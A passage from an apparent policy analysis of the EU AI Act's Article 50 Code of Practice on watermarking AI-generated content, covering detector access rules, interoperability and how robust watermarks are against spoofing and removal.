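Article 50 also requires that marked output be detectable, so signatories have to offer a free detector. The detector must be open to the general public if they may see the content. For plain text, providers may limit access to verified experts while the results remain unreliable, as Anthropic and OpenAI have done.

Some of the detection rules affect how much access an attacker has. Signatories may supply the detector as a web service, a public specification or a program, and the Code encourages those who supply a program to make it run on ordinary devices. For most watermarks, a downloadable detector would give attackers the key. But the Code also requires good cybersecurity practice where uncontrolled access could endanger the mark, which should rule out publishing a detector that reveals the key.

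Under the Code, regulators, the media, fact-checkers, independent researchers and universities must get free access to the detector, with no limit on the number of requests. This is the Code's most useful provision for checking robustness claims, because researchers can run their own informed attacks and submit the results to the real detector. It also creates many accounts that an attacker could borrow or steal to check which edits escape detection.

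The December draft required detectors to show users confidence scores. Milis and colleagues found that such scores help attackers far more than a plain yes or no. The final Code drops that requirement, though it lets providers show which parts of the content carry the mark. It also encourages them to reserve detailed results for some users.

By 2 February 2027, signatories must also make their watermark detectors work together. They can adopt a common way of sending queries, join a shared detection service, or add a *signpost*, a publicly readable mark that indicates which detector to use. An attacker could also read the signpost to learn which provider's scheme to target. This would weaken schemes that rely on attackers not knowing the scheme, but not those that follow Kerckhoffs's principle.

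### Is a modest requirement enough?

The best support for modest requirements comes from *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Text Content* (Puccetti, 2026), a study done under contract to the Commission. It compares watermarks, signed metadata and three other approaches, and finds that none meets every requirement of Article 50. Marks that survive heavy editing are open to piggyback spoofing, while unforgeable marks are easy to remove. Combining a watermark with signed metadata does not solve this, since an attacker can strip the metadata, edit the text and use the surviving watermark to incriminate the provider.

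If the rules demanded resistance to informed attackers, probably no text watermark now in use would comply. Zhang and colleagues' impossibility proof suggests that better engineering may never fully solve this problem. Most people who pass on AI content are not trying to hide where it came from, and a mark that survives compression and cropping is useful in those cases. Determined people can also avoid marks altogether by running a model on their own computers. The December draft would have required companies that publish a model's weights to build a mark into them, though according to its glossary such a mark has limited security because its key ships with the model. The March draft dropped the requirement, and WITNESS objected that people spreading disinformation would then face "zero friction".

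A legal duty gives the word *robust* more authority than the tests justify. Infostart reported that students who hand in a chatbot's work now take a much greater risk, but this is true only of those who don't rewrite it. A teacher who knows that the law requires watermarks may treat a detector's failure to find one as evidence that a student wrote the essay. Forgery could do more harm, because signatories must let users download a detection result as a digitally signed document. The signature proves what the detector reported, not that the watermark is genuine, so someone who forged a watermark could present an authentic certificate for it.

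The case for modest rules applies to requiring that marks survive an informed attack, but not to requiring that providers run one and report the result, which a large provider could easily do. Article 50's feasibility qualification also makes such a test hard to avoid, because a provider that defends a weak mark by claiming that nothing better was feasible needs evidence of how the alternatives perform. Comparing them under random edits can favour the wrong design, as the fixed green list showed.

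The authorities could obtain that evidence without any change to the Code. They can request access to a signatory's marking and detection systems, and EU confidentiality rules protect any trade secrets they receive, so they could give testers the full design without publishing it. Outside researchers can also prompt some fixes, because signatories must correct any substantiated shortcoming that third parties report. If a paraphrasing attack defeated a text watermark, the provider could argue that no better mark exists. That argument would be harder to make for an image watermark defeated by averaging, since several image schemes have already withstood that attack.
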